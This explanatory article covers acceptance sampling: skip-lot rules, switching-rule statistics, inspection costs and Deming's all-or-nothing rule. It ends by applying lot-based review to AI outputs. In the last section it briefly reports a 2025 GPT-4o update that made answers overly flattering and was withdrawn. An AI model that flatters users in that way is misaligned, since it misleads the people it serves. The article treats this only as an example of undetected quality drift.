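The inspection frequency at the start of State 2 depends on how many lots the product needed to qualify. If the product then earns 50 points and ten consecutive acceptances again, the customer moves to the next lower frequency.

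A single rejection interrupts the skipping, and so does an accepted lot that resets the score, which in the example means a sample with three defective items. After the defect rate jumps to 3%, about 72% of inspected lots interrupt the skipping, although the customer rejects only 52%. When the customer inspects two lots in five, the resets shorten the average wait for an interruption from 4.8 lots to 3.5. Resets also cause more false alarms. At a defect rate of 1%, about 13% of inspected lots interrupt the skipping, although the customer rejects only 4%.

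To requalify, the product needs 18 points within six lots, with at least four consecutive acceptances. Four very good lots are enough, and so are six lots with two defective items each. The customer then resumes skipping at the next higher inspection frequency, so it skips fewer lots than before. If the product falls short within six lots, or if any lot in State 3 fails or resets the score, the customer disqualifies it and returns to State 1. ISO also provides for disqualifying or suspending the supplier as a whole.

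### A working case in military rations

The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) uses skip-lot sampling for the packaged food it buys for the armed forces. DLA Troop Support's *Procedures for Alternative Skip-Lot End-Item Inspection Requirements for Government End-Item Verification Inspections* (2020) adapts the American skip-lot standard, ANSI/ASQ S1, and has the same three states as ISO 2859-3.

The agency skips only its own inspections. The contractor must still inspect every lot, though a contractor already in State 2 may get permission to use checks made during production instead. A government inspector also reviews the records of every lot, including the skipped ones. The agency accepts a skipped lot based on the contractor's results.

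Ten good lots show that the process was good when it made them, but not whether the contractor would notice a change. While skipping is in force, the contractor is often the only one who could notice, so the agency examines the contractor's quality system before it looks at the product's record. The contractor needs a written quality plan that the agency has rated acceptable, staff who understand the procedures, and a system that can detect and correct shifts in quality. The agency audits the system at least once a year.

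The product has to meet several conditions as well:

- the contractor has produced it for at least six months, with at least one lot a month;
- the last ten lots were on normal inspection, and the government inspector accepted each of them at the first inspection;
- the government's results show that quality stayed within the AQLs;
- the contractor's results for the ten lots agree statistically with the government's.

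SkSP-2 has no equivalent of the last condition. Both parties inspect the same ten lots, and the agency compares how many defects each found. This tests the contractor's inspection, which the agency is about to rely on. A contractor whose inspectors overlook defects can fail even when all ten lots are good enough to accept.

The rules also limit what a contractor can gain by choosing which lots to offer. If the contractor holds back a lot made before or during the qualifying series and offers it later, that lot cannot be skipped. Otherwise a contractor could offer the ten best lots first and submit the doubtful ones once skipping had begun. If a contractor's own inspection finds a bad lot, the agency ignores that lot when determining skip-lot status. Reporting such a lot therefore does not hurt the contractor's status, but the contractor may not knowingly submit it for government inspection.

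Some checks are never eligible for skipping. For food in flexible pouches, the agency does not skip the examination of filled and sealed pouches for critical defects, the most serious class.

Skipping starts at the 1-in-4 frequency and can move to 1-in-6 after at least a year without a failed government inspection. The contracting officer must approve the start of skipping and can end it at any time. If a lot fails an examination, the agency suspends skipping for that examination only. After a packaging failure, for instance, the packaging of every lot is checked, but examinations of the food can still be skipped. To requalify, the contractor needs five consecutive acceptances within the next ten lots, and the two sets of results must again agree. Skipping then resumes at the old frequency, which is more lenient than ISO's rule of resuming at a higher inspection frequency.

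A product is disqualified if it fails to requalify within ten lots, if production stops for two months during State 3, or if it shifts between States 2 and 3 more than once within two months. The agency can also disqualify a product when no lot has failed, for example after a serious customer complaint or when the contractor departs from the quality plan.

DLA Troop Support illustrates the rules with a series of 26 lots. A product failure at lot 1 delays qualification until lot 11, and skipping starts with lot 12. Lot 18 fails its packaging examination, so the inspector examines the packaging of lots 19 to 22. All four pass, and the inspector starts skipping packaging checks again with lot 23. Resuming after four acceptances contradicts the agency's text and flow charts, which require five.

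### Why the customer chooses the lots at random

ISO describes the random choice of lots as an extension of the random choice of items within a lot. The inspected lots have to represent the skipped ones, and a fixed pattern can accidentally prevent this. If two shifts make alternate lots and the customer inspects every second lot, all the inspected lots come from the same shift, and the customer learns nothing about the other. A fixed pattern also lets the supplier predict which lots will be inspected and take more care with those.

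The agency's inspectors may choose lots by rolling a six-sided die or by another method, provided the contractor doesn't know which lots they will inspect until after offering them. At the 1-in-4 frequency, the inspector picks one of the next four lots. After inspecting it, the inspector picks from the four lots that follow it, so if the first pick is lot 2, the next is lot 3, 4, 5 or 6.

Under this procedure, the government inspects 40% of lots in the long run, not the one in four that the name suggests. The distance from one inspected lot to the next is one, two, three or four lots with equal probability, so the average is 2.5. In the agency's example, the inspector examines the product in six of the 15 lots from 12 to 26, which is also 40%. At the 1-in-6 frequency, the government inspects about 29% of lots.

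The procedure never skips more than three lots in a row at the 1-in-4 frequency. A customer who decides on each lot independently, with the same 40% chance of inspection, would skip four or more in a row after about 13% of inspections. But the agency's limit makes the choice partly predictable. Just after an inspection, the next lot has only a 25% chance of being inspected, and after three skipped lots inspection is certain. A contractor who offers lots one at a time can work out these chances. Independent choices keep the chance the same for every lot but allow occasional long gaps.

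### Skip-lot sampling in the new ISO 2859-1

The third edition of ISO 2859-1 brings skip-lot sampling into the main standard. The procedure is optional, and Vandenbemden describes it as another step in the switching rules. In the 2025 final draft, ISO defines it as accepting some lots without inspection when the results for the ten immediately preceding lots meet the stated criteria. The customer chooses the inspected lots at random, at a frequency of two in five, as in the worked example above. The ration inspectors happen to achieve the same frequency with their 1-in-4 rule.

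A single frequency is simpler than the series of frequencies in ISO 2859-3, but it gives an excellent supplier no further reward. Suppliers can move to skip-lot sampling from normal or reduced inspection, and they can be returned to normal inspection. As in the older standard, both the supplier and the product have to qualify. According to ISO, the published edition, like the draft, makes the procedures for choosing lots at random binding, while its comparison of skip-lot and continuous inspection is for information only.

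ISO 2859-3 remained current after its 2024 review, so a contract that specifies only "ISO skip-lot sampling" could refer to either procedure.

### Smaller samples or fewer lots

A supplier with a very good record may be eligible for both reduced inspection and skip-lot sampling. The previous edition of ISO 2859-3 had an annex on choosing between them, according to the British Standards Institution's contents list. The two methods can be compared directly in the running example because they require the same amount of sampling. Reduced inspection takes 50 items from every lot, and skip-lot sampling takes 125 items from two in every five lots, which is also 50 per lot on average. The figures below use the American reduced plan, which returns the supplier to normal inspection after two defective items, and the simple SkSP-2 rule.

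| | Reduced inspection | Skipping at two in five |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a return to full inspection after a jump to 3% | 2.3 lots | 4.8 lots |
| How often a supplier steady at 1% loses the privilege | about once in 11 lots | about once in 65 lots |
| Chance of rejecting one isolated lot with 10% defective items | about 3 in 4 | 2 in 5 |

Reduced inspection reacts about twice as fast as skipping to a lasting decline, and it is much better at catching a single bad lot. If the customer skips that lot, larger samples from the other lots won't reveal the problem. Reduced inspection is therefore the better choice when bad lots tend to occur one at a time, when a missed one would do serious harm, or when the customer has no good reason to trust the supplier's own checks. Skipping makes more sense when each inspection has a high fixed cost and the supplier reliably inspects every lot.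 It also causes far fewer false alarms, so a decent supplier is left undisturbed for longer.

Parker and Kessler (1981), in *A Modified Skip-Lot Sampling Plan*, propose a compromise in which the customer samples at least one unit from every lot. One unit is enough to reveal a fault that affects the whole lot, such as the wrong product in the boxes. But if 10% of the units in a lot are defective, a single sampled unit would be defective only one time in ten, and the customer would still have to pay for a visit to every lot.

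## What the rules achieve and how fast they react

An operating characteristic curve gives the chance of accepting a lot under one plan. Over years of deliveries, a supplier will spend some time on normal inspection, some on tightened inspection and perhaps some on reduced inspection, so the long-run share of lots accepted depends on how long each stay lasts. The length of a stay on normal inspection also shows how soon tightening follows a drop in quality.

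These long-run results assume that every item in every lot has the same chance of being defective. The foreword to *MIL-STD-105E* also assumes a series of lots from a stable environment. The results apply to a supplier whose defect rate is steady, or has jumped once and stayed at the new level, but not to a process that drifts or has occasional bad days.

### Inspection as a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* is a model that moves at random between a set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state. In a model of inspection, each state therefore has to include the part of the supplier's record that still affects switching. Normal inspection needs five states. One is for no rejection in the last four lots, and the other four are for a latest rejection one, two, three or four lots ago. On tightened inspection, the state is the number of lots accepted in a row, from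 zero to four.

Let *P* be the probability that a lot passes the normal plan. The average stay on normal inspection, *N*, follows in three steps:

1. From a clean record, the first rejection comes after 1/(1 − *P*) lots on average.
2. The next four lots decide what happens, or fewer if a second rejection comes sooner. The customer inspects an average of 1 + *P* + *P*² + *P*³ of them, which equals (1 − *P*⁴)/(1 − *P*).
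3. With probability *P*⁴ all four pass, the record is clean again and the wait starts afresh. Otherwise the supplier moves to tightened inspection.

Adding these up gives N = 1/(1 − P) + (1 − P⁴)/(1 − P) + P⁴N, and solving for *N* gives

N = (2 − P⁴) / [(1 − P)(1 − P⁴)]

For tightened inspection, let *T* be the probability that a lot passes the tightened plan. An attempt at five acceptances in a row ends with the first rejection or the fifth acceptance, and lasts (1 − *T*⁵)/(1 − *T*) lots on average. It succeeds with probability *T*⁵, so the supplier needs 1/*T*⁵ attempts on average. If nothing else ends the stay, its average length is

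M = (1 − T⁵) / [(1 − T)T⁵]

In the running example, with samples of 125 and an AQL of 1%, a supplier exactly at the limit has *P* = 0.9617 and *P*⁴ = 0.8555. The stay on normal inspection is then 1.1445/(0.0383 × 0.1445), or about 207 lots (about 215 by the exact binomial calculation). The long-run share of lots accepted is (NP + MT)/(N + M), the average of the two plans' acceptance probabilities weighted by the time spent under each. The table leaves out reduced inspection and the stopping rule.

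| True defect rate | Average stay on normal | Average stay on tightened | Accepted under the normal plan alone | Accepted with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 17,000 lots | 5 lots | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 1% | 207 lots | 8 lots | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1.5% | 29 lots | 16 lots | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 2% | 10 lots | 44 lots | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3% | 4 lots | 846 lots | 0.48 | 0.28 |

A supplier whose defect rate is at the limit spends less than 4% of the time on tightened inspection. At a 2% defect rate, this rises to about 81% of the time, and at 3% to nearly all of it. The scheme is therefore about as lenient as the normal plan for good suppliers and about as strict as the tightened plan for bad ones. With switching, the customer rejects only 4% of lots at the limit but 42% at a 2% defect rate, nearly as many as under a permanently tightened plan.

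### How soon tightening follows a decline

If a supplier with a clean record suddenly gets worse, the average number of lots spent on normal inspection is also the average reaction time. Inspection is tightened after an average of about 10 lots if the defect rate jumps to 2%, and about 4 if it jumps to 3%.

The wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. After a jump to 2%, the customer has a 35% chance of tightening inspection within five lots and about an even chance within seven. About one time in nine, the supplier is still on normal inspection after 20 lots. After a jump to 3%, the chance of tightening within five lots is 83%.

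A supplier on reduced inspection takes longer to reach tightened inspection because it has to return to normal inspection first. That happens when the customer finds two or more defective items in a sample of 50, which takes 3.8 lots on average at a 2% defect rate and 2.3 at 3%. Including the time then spent on normal inspection, tightening takes about 14 lots at 2% and about 6 at 3%. A supplier at 2% rarely gets back to reduced inspection in the meantime, since ten samples would have to contain no more than 7 defective items in total, and the average is 25. If a lot rejected under reduced inspection counts as the first of the two rejections needed for tightening, both totals fall by about a third of a lot.

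The smaller decline in quality does more harm before the customer reacts. Starting from reduced inspection, the customer accepts about 460 defective items before tightening if the defect rate jumps to 2%, but only about 240 if it jumps to 3%. Lots at 3% contain more defective items, but the customer accepts far fewer of those lots before tightening.

Many contracts end before the long-run averages apply. Yang (1990), in *A renewal look at switching rules in the MIL-STD-105D sampling system*, derived the average defect rate that reaches the customer. Like the calculation above, the paper treats inspection as a *renewal process*, one that repeatedly starts afresh. This method is simpler than solving the full Markov chain, and it gives a formula for a limited number of lots. In a ten-lot contract with a supplier whose defect rate is 2%, about seven lots get normal inspection, and the customer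 accepts about 70% of the lots, compared with 58% in the long run. More than a third of such contracts end before inspection is tightened.

### Adding the stopping rule

The long stays on tightened inspection shown in the table could not happen under the full rules. A supplier at 3% would need 846 lots on average to get five acceptances in a row, and inspection would be discontinued long before then.

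Under the 1963 rule, the customer stops sampling if the supplier has not returned to normal inspection within ten lots. The average stay on tightened inspection is then

E = 10 − T⁵[5 + 10(1 − T)]

If a stay on tightened inspection ends in discontinuation with probability *s*, the supplier goes through an average of 1/*s* cycles of normal and then tightened inspection before sampling stops, which takes an average of (N + E)/*s* lots. At a 2% defect rate, this is (10.3 + 9.5)/0.844, or about 23 lots. The second column comes from a similar calculation for the 1989 rule, which stops sampling at the fifth rejection during one stay on tightened inspection.

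| True defect rate | Lots until stopped, 1963 rule | Lots until stopped, 1989 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,200 | about 6,500 |
| 1.5% | 67 | 105 |
| 2% | 23 | 25 |
| 3% | 14 | 11 |

The later rule takes more than five times as long to react to a supplier at the limit, but only two lots longer to react to a supplier at 2%. Both columns assume a start from normal inspection with a clean record. Starting from reduced inspection adds about four lots at 2% and two at 3%.

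Brown and Rutemiller pointed out in their analysis of the 1963 standard that every supplier with a constant defect rate above zero will eventually reach discontinuation, the only state a supplier cannot leave. This is because a bad enough run of luck will occur at some point, though a good supplier may deliver millions of lots first.

### Brown and Rutemiller's figures for the full scheme

Reduced inspection is harder to include in the calculation. Whether a supplier qualifies for it depends on the total number of defective items in ten samples, which a record of acceptances and rejections doesn't show. Brown and Rutemiller modelled normal, tightened and reduced inspection as three linked chains. For a supplier with ten acceptances but too many defective items, they calculated how the total would change as each new lot replaced an old one.

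Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, published results from this model for dozens of plans. Their figures for the plan in the running example are:

| True defect rate | Average sample per lot | Lots rejected | Lots until discontinuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68 | 0.1% | about 7 million |
| 0.75% | 99 | 1.0% | 28,432 |
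| 1% | 117 | 3.7% | 1,314 |
| 1.25% | 123 | 8.6% | 205 |
| 1.5% | 125 | 15.9% | 67 |
| 2% | 125 | 34.5% | 23 |
| 3% | 125 | 66.4% | 14 |

Suppliers with defect rates of 1.5% and above almost never qualify for reduced inspection, so the simple formulas give the same results for them. At 1%, reduced inspection lengthens the average time until discontinuation from about 1,200 lots to 1,314.

A supplier at 0.5% has an average sample size of 68, which means that about three quarters of its lots are on reduced inspection. For a supplier exactly at the limit, the share is only about 11%.

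A supplier just above the 1% limit can continue for a long time. If 1.25% of its items are defective, the customer accepts about 187 lots before sampling stops, containing about 4,700 defective items. A supplier at 2% gets about 600 defective items through, and one at 3% fewer than 300. The scheme removes bad suppliers quickly but distinguishes poorly between 1.25% and 1%.

Brown and Rutemiller knew that real defect rates vary. They argued that their tables still give an upper bound if the supplier can name a worst-case defect rate, since a process that never exceeds 1.5% should have no more lots rejected than one that is always at 1.5%. A supplier can use the bound to budget for inspection, but it doesn't measure how soon the customer would notice a temporary decline in quality.

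### What inspection costs

Brown and Rutemiller also used the tables to calculate costs per item. In their main example, a process makes exactly 4% defective items in lots of 100, under an AQL of 4%. Inspecting an item costs $1.80 in a sample and $1.20 when the whole lot is inspected. Replacing a defective item costs $10 if inspection finds it and $30 if it turns up later in production. Each discontinuation costs $600.

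The total is $1.36 per item, compared with $1.60 if inspectors check everything. About 95 cents of the $1.36 pays for defective items that get through and turn up later, so the comparison is sensitive to the $30 cost of a late replacement. By the same formula, full inspection becomes cheaper once that cost exceeds about $37.

They then looked for the AQL that would make this process cheapest to inspect. The strictest of the six they tried, 1%, was cheapest at $1.18 per item, even though the customer would reject half the lots and stop sampling after 16. This result depends on an implausibly low cost of $600 per stop. That amount is supposed to include full inspection of the next ten lots, but at $1.20 per item the inspection alone would cost $1,200, and replacing the 40 or so defective items found would cost another $400. At $1,600 per stop, the cost under the 1% AQL rises to $1.56 per item,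 and the loosest AQL, 10%, becomes the cheapest at $1.29.

Brown and Rutemiller's earlier example, a manufacturer of metal castings, gives a more robust result. Under an AQL of 4%, the manufacturer's inspection costs increased by 67% when the share of defective castings rose from 4% to 5%. Lot size had an even larger effect, with inspection costing 14 cents per casting in lots of 500 and more than three times as much in lots of about 60.

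### The complaint from Japan

Japanese manufacturers objected that the switching rules of MIL-STD-105D were too severe on goods of acceptable quality. Koyama had reached a similar conclusion in 1969. According to Brown and Rutemiller, he used signal flow graphs (diagrams of states joined by weighted arrows) and found that a supplier whose quality stayed at the AQL was relatively likely to enter tightened inspection. Their own model confirmed this, particularly for small lots.

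The strength of the complaint depends on the plan. It is weak in the running example, where the full scheme rejects 3.7% of lots from a supplier at the limit and the normal plan alone would reject 3.8%. For lots of 51 to 150 items with the same AQL, the normal plan samples only 13 items and accepts a lot only if none of them is defective. A supplier at the limit then has 13.8% of its lots rejected and spends about a quarter of the time on tightened inspection. But the normal plan alone would reject 12.2% of these lots, so changing the switching rules could not reduce rejections much. The manufacturers had a better case against the stopping rule, which this supplier would trigger after 94 lots on average.

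A Japanese proposal by Ohmae led to new switching rules, which the Japanese Standards Association adopted. They differed from the American rules in four ways:

- Tightening required one rejected lot and a total number of defective items in the last five lots that reached a new limit number.
- Sampling stopped after five rejections on tightened inspection, instead of after ten lots.
- The limit numbers for earning reduced inspection were lower.
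- Some reduced plans allowed one defective item, instead of none, before the supplier lost reduced inspection.

The new limit number for tightening is so high that a supplier at the AQL would reach it in only about 1 in 200 sets of five lots. In the running example, the limit number is about 14 defective items among 625, while a supplier at the AQL would average 6.25. If two lots fail narrowly with four defective items each and the other three have one each, the total is 11 and the supplier stays on normal inspection. If a single lot has 11 defective items and the other four have one each, the total is 15 and tightened inspection begins immediately. Unlike the American rule, the Japanese rule thus takes account of how badly a lot failed. The drawback is that the customer has to keep another running total and consult another table.

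In *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics* (1975), Brown and Rutemiller compared the American and Japanese rules with a simpler set of their own. Their version kept the American rules for tightening and stopping but dropped the limit numbers. A supplier would qualify for reduced inspection with 10 acceptances in a row from the start of normal inspection, or 14 in a row after a rejection.

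One of the tested plans has an AQL of 0.4%, a sample size of 315 and an acceptance number of 3. When the defect rate equals the AQL, its samples contain 1.26 defective items on average, almost the same as in the running example. The table gives the share of lots accepted in the long run, with the ten lots after each discontinuation counted as rejected. This lowers the figures for poor suppliers.

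| True defect rate | American rules | Japanese rules | Brown and Rutemiller's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the AQL | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Twice the AQL | about 0.45 | 0.370 | 0.460 |
| Three times the AQL | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.193 |

(The figure of 0.45 follows from their 1974 tables.)

In this case, the Japanese rules are stricter on bad suppliers without benefiting acceptable ones. Brown and Rutemiller's results for an AQL of 0.4% do not support their conclusion that, with reduced inspection included, the Japanese rules nearly always accept more lots of AQL quality or better. For suppliers exactly at this AQL, the Japanese rules accept slightly more lots under the two plans with the smallest samples, and slightly fewer under the three with larger samples. Under the smallest plan, acceptance rises from 83.2% to 84.6%. Without reduced inspection, Brown and Rutemiller found that the Japanese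 rules accepted fewer lots from good suppliers at every AQL they examined.

Their own rules accept more lots at the AQL because, without a limit number, suppliers who are only just good enough can qualify for reduced inspection, and the reduced plan rarely rejects anything. The ISO switching score also uses no limit numbers but keeps more of the selectivity they provide.

The Japanese change to the stopping rule has lasted best. MIL-STD-105E and the 1999 ISO edition both base the rule on a count of five rejections on tightened inspection.

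### Using the tables without the switching rules

A customer can apply the same sample size and acceptance number to every lot without keeping the records needed to switch. Schilling and Sheesley, two statisticians at General Electric, called the switching rules "an integral and necessary part" of the military scheme. Their two-part 1978 study examined how the rules affect the scheme's operating characteristics and provided complete tables for customers who use the rules. The tables give the probability of acceptance, the average sample size, the total amount of inspection when rejected lots are checked in full, and the average defect rate that reaches the customer after those checks.

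Such a customer mainly loses protection against mediocre suppliers. Suppose a supplier whose items are 2% defective offers 100 lots of 2,000 items. Under the normal plan alone, the customer would accept about 3,000 defective items and could continue at this rate indefinitely. With tightened inspection but no stopping rule, the customer would accept about 58 lots in the long run, with about 2,300 defective items. Under the full 1963 rules, the customer would accept about 15 lots, with about 600 defective items, before sampling stops and the supplier has to correct the process.

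Ignoring the rules also wastes work when the supplier is good. Over 100 lots from a supplier at 0.5%, the customer inspects 12,500 items under the normal plan and about 6,800 under the full scheme. The full scheme saves nearly half of the work with hardly any increase in risk, as long as the supplier stays that good.

Some customers may want to keep reduced inspection, which saves them money, and drop the rules that lead to arguments with suppliers. They would still return a declining supplier to normal inspection after a few lots, but a supplier at 2% would then stay on normal inspection until the contract ended, with three in four of its lots accepted.

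## Steady production and changing AI systems

Switching rules base the level of inspection for the next lot on the results of past lots, so the standards allow reduced inspection only while production is steady.

The rules in the 2025 draft of ISO 2859-1 are intended for products from one supplier, made by one process and judged on one quality characteristic. The draft defines the process average as the quality level while the process is in statistical control. It also explains that the customer's decision on a lot implicitly rests on an estimate of the process's defect rate. If a customer pooled lots from two suppliers, one with 0.5% defective items and one with 3.5%, the estimate would be about 2%, which is wrong for both suppliers.

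A process can also be so steady that sampling individual lots serves little purpose.

### What a sample reveals about the rest of its lot

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved that if every item is defective independently and with the same fixed probability, the number of defective items in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. In the running example, a sample of 125 leaves 1,875 items uninspected. At a defect rate of 2%, an average of 37.5 of those are defective, whether the inspector found none in the sample or six. The customer accepts the lot in the first case and rejects it in the second, even though the uninspected items are equally good on average.

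The sample gives no information about the rest of the lot because the two are separate groups of items and no item's quality depends on another's. In the same way, the results of 125 tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next 1,875. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, reaches the same result by a longer derivation. He first draws a lot from the process and then a sample from the lot, and adds up the probabilities over every possible number of defective items in the lot. The sample has the same distribution as one taken directly from the process, so a customer who only wants to monitor the process gains nothing by forming lots first.

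The theorem holds because two effects cancel exactly when the defect rate is fixed. The first is that defective items in the sample are no longer in the remainder. If a lot of 2,000 contains exactly 40 defective items, a sample with six leaves 34 in the remainder, and a sample with none leaves 40. The second is that nobody knows the total in advance, and a sample with six is more likely to come from a lot with a high total. The theorem seems wrong to someone who imagines a lot with a fixed number of defective items, because they consider only the first effect.

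Barnett was replying to an article in *Quality Australia* by Allison and Ude, who had concluded from the theorem that a sample contains no information about its lot. He pointed out that the sample is part of the lot. After finding *r* defective items in a sample of *n* from a lot of *N*, the customer should expect the whole lot to contain

(N − n)p + r

defective items. In the example, this is 37.5 after a clean sample and 43.5 after a sample with six. The sample reduces the variance of the customer's estimate by *n*/*N*, or about 6%. Even this small gain disappears if the supplier replaces the six defective items with good ones, since the expected number is then 37.5 again. Barnett agreed with Mood that, when the process is in control, it is unsound to let the sample decide whether to inspect the remainder.

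The theorem treats the defect rate as known. If the customer doesn't know it, six defective items in a sample are evidence of a high rate, and therefore of more defective items in the rest of the lot. But if the rate is constant, they are equally strong evidence about every other lot from the same supplier, including those the customer has already accepted, so they give no reason to single out this lot.

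### Deming's rule of all or nothing

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on quality management, argued in his book *Out of the Crisis* that the customer should inspect either everything or nothing, depending on cost. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting an item and *k*₂ the cost of repairing the damage if a defective item gets through. If the customer inspects a share *s* of the items, the average cost per item is

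s × k₁ + (1 − s) × p × k₂

The cost of finding a replacement is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison. The cost changes linearly as *s* goes from 0 to 1, so it is always lowest at one end of that range. Inspecting everything is cheaper than inspecting nothing if the defect rate exceeds *k*₁/*k*₂, and more expensive if the rate is lower.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality control, works through two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a television with a bad one, which gives a break-even defect rate of 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, but the company tested all 60 in each television, wasting almost $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Mistakes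 occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so checking every transaction saved money.

The same reasoning applies to Brown and Rutemiller's main cost example, where sampling cost $1.36 per item and full inspection cost $1.60. Skipping inspection would have been cheaper than either, at $1.20 per item, because the manufacturer would pay only for late replacements of the 4% of items that were defective, at $30 each.

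Deming's rule considers one part at a time. It assumes that the customer tests the finished product, that the product fails the test if and only if the part is defective, and that replacement parts are available. The supplier's process must also be in statistical control. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the process remains in control. Some sampling therefore continues under Deming's rule, to detect changes in the process.

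### Quality that varies and persists

The usual reply to Deming is that real processes don't stay in control. Tools wear out, materials change and new staff make mistakes. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, explains that the classical sampling systems include restrictions to protect against outliers. These restrictions would be unnecessary if the process never changed.

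Variation alone does not justify switching rules, though. Suppose three suppliers each average 1% defective items:

- The first has a constant rate of 1%.
- The second makes good lots at 0.5% and bad lots at 3%, with one lot in five bad and the bad lots scattered at random.
- The third makes the same mixture of good and bad lots, but in long spells. A bad spell lasts 20 lots on average and a good one lasts 80.

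The first two rows of the table assume that the customer applies the normal plan to every lot. The other rows add the rules for tightened inspection but leave out reduced inspection and the stopping rule.

| | Constant rate | Scattered bad lots | Long bad spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average defect rate in the rest of a rejected lot | 1% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Average defect rate in the next lot | 1% | 1% | 2.8% |
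| Share of good lots on tightened inspection | – | 20% | 5% |
| Share of bad lots on tightened inspection | – | 20% | 83% |
| Share of bad lots accepted | – | 44% | 31% |

For the supplier with a constant rate, a rejection gives no information about the rest of the lot, as Mood's theorem predicts. When bad lots are scattered, sampling is useful because about 97% of rejected lots are bad. But a rejection doesn't change the odds that the next lot is good, so the customer is as likely to tighten inspection on a good lot as on a bad one. Past results predict the next lot only when bad lots come in long spells, and the customer then applies the stricter plan mostly to bad lots.

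For switching to help, bad spells also have to last longer than the customer takes to react. If they lasted only two lots on average, the chance that the next lot is bad would still rise from 20% to 49% after a rejection. But at a 3% defect rate the customer takes about four lots to switch to tightened inspection, and by then most of these spells would be over.

Deming's rule and switching rules are compatible when quality persists from lot to lot. Suppose the break-even rate is 2%. A customer who knows that a supplier is always at 1% should make only occasional checks. If the supplier instead has long spells of good and bad quality, the customer should inspect all of the next lot after a rejection, when the expected rate is 2.8%, and only a sample of it after an acceptance, when the expected rate is 0.8%. The samples are worth their cost because the customer can use them to tell when to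 change from one policy to the other.

Differences between suppliers count as variation too. The long-run results in the previous section assume a rate that is constant but unknown to the customer. Even if no supplier's rate ever changes, the rules help a customer separate suppliers at 2% from those at 0.5%.

### What counts as a lot of AI outputs

ISO defines an item to include a service or an activity, so an AI system's answer, summary or piece of code can be an item. It is harder to decide which outputs were made "under essentially the same conditions".

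In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, a research note on AI-written software, Camargo (2026) argues that the production process includes the model, its configuration and context, the tools, the people who intervene, and the *harness* (the software that coordinates the model and its tools). Changing the model or the harness can change the results even if the request stays the same. He also warns that using one model for unrelated programs doesn't make them "a homogeneous production batch".

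Camargo reports no new data, but an experiment by two risk analysts supports his point about conditions. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked a small Google model to classify a borrower who earns €60,000 a year and pays €24,000 on debts. The prompt contained the rules, which classify a debt-to-income ratio of 40% as medium risk. They tried five wordings of the question and repeated the runs at several settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. The share of wrong answers depended strongly on the wording. Asking the model to review the ratio did not solve the problem, and some changes made the results worse.

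The people using a system can also affect its outputs. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for the best music album ever, *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90% of the answers at the lowest temperature. When they added that the user was American, its share fell to 36% and *Abbey Road* became the most common answer. Neither answer is defective, but if the correct answer depends on the user, a similar shift could change the defect rate.

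The AI outputs in a lot therefore need to share a model version, prompt, set of tools and type of task. Two thousand invoice summaries from one week could form a lot. If half of the outputs were legal letters, a serious problem with the letters could be missed. With 0.5% of the summaries and 3.5% of the letters defective, the average would be 2%, and the lot would pass normal review about 75% of the time. A sample of 125 letters alone would pass only about 36% of the time.

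The developer of the model and the company that writes the prompt and connects the tools can usually both change the quality of the outputs. The company is the natural choice for the role of supplier because it decides which model to use and can correct the prompt. However, it may not control the developer's changes to the model, just as a factory may not control changes to the raw materials it buys.

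### Changes behind an unchanged name

Such changes can happen without a new model name. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that infrastructure faults had degraded its Claude models' answers over the preceding weeks. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, so outputs of different quality went out under the same model name on the same day. An inspection lot produced then would have mixed outputs from two processes, and the customer could not have separated them.

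In April 2025, a deliberate update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made its answers too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Customers who reviewed only factual accuracy might not have noticed the change. So a good record on one quality characteristic gives little protection against a change in another.

Customers also change models themselves, sometimes because they have to. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a public application that extracts information from car recall notices. It launched with one OpenAI model, and the researchers changed one input in the code to test it with a cheaper model. They plan further changes as OpenAI retires older models. In a test of two models on 30 notices, reviewers rated individual fields fully correct 98.6% of the time. That result cannot be assumed to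 hold for the models' successors.

Megahed and colleagues treat a model and its instructions as a measurement system, like a gauge in a factory. They distinguish *repeatability*, whether the same model gives consistent results for the same document, from *reproducibility*, whether different models give results consistent with one another. High repeatability justifies relying on a model's record for as long as that model is in use. Relying on the record after a change of model also requires high reproducibility. The researchers compared two models but did not formally study either property.

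Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest measuring drift by storing the distribution of answers to a fixed prompt and comparing it with the distributions from later runs. One of their measures is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares in the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

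This method needs enough runs to distinguish drift from chance. In the music experiment, which had 50 runs per condition, a change in the leading album's share was described as real if it exceeded six percentage points, or three answers in 50. An album with a true share of 90% would exceed that threshold by chance in about a quarter of comparisons. The threshold is adequate for describing an experiment, but a customer who used it to monitor a model would get far too many false alarms. The distance also measures any change in the answers, including improvements, so it can't replace a count of defective outputs.

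### Which changes should end reduced review

Under the factory rules, irregular or delayed production ends reduced inspection even if the latest lots have all passed. The past results no longer describe the present process, although the customer has no evidence that quality is worse. The same reasoning would support ending reduced review of an AI system's outputs when the system changes.

| Change | Effect on the record |
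|---|---|
| New model version or different model | End reduced review and start a new record under normal review |
| New prompt, tools or settings | The same, unless repeated tests show that the defect rate has not risen |
| New type of task or group of users | Start a separate series of lots |
| Fault or update reported by the developer | End reduced review and re-examine lots accepted since the change |
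| Pause in use with no other change | Keep the record |

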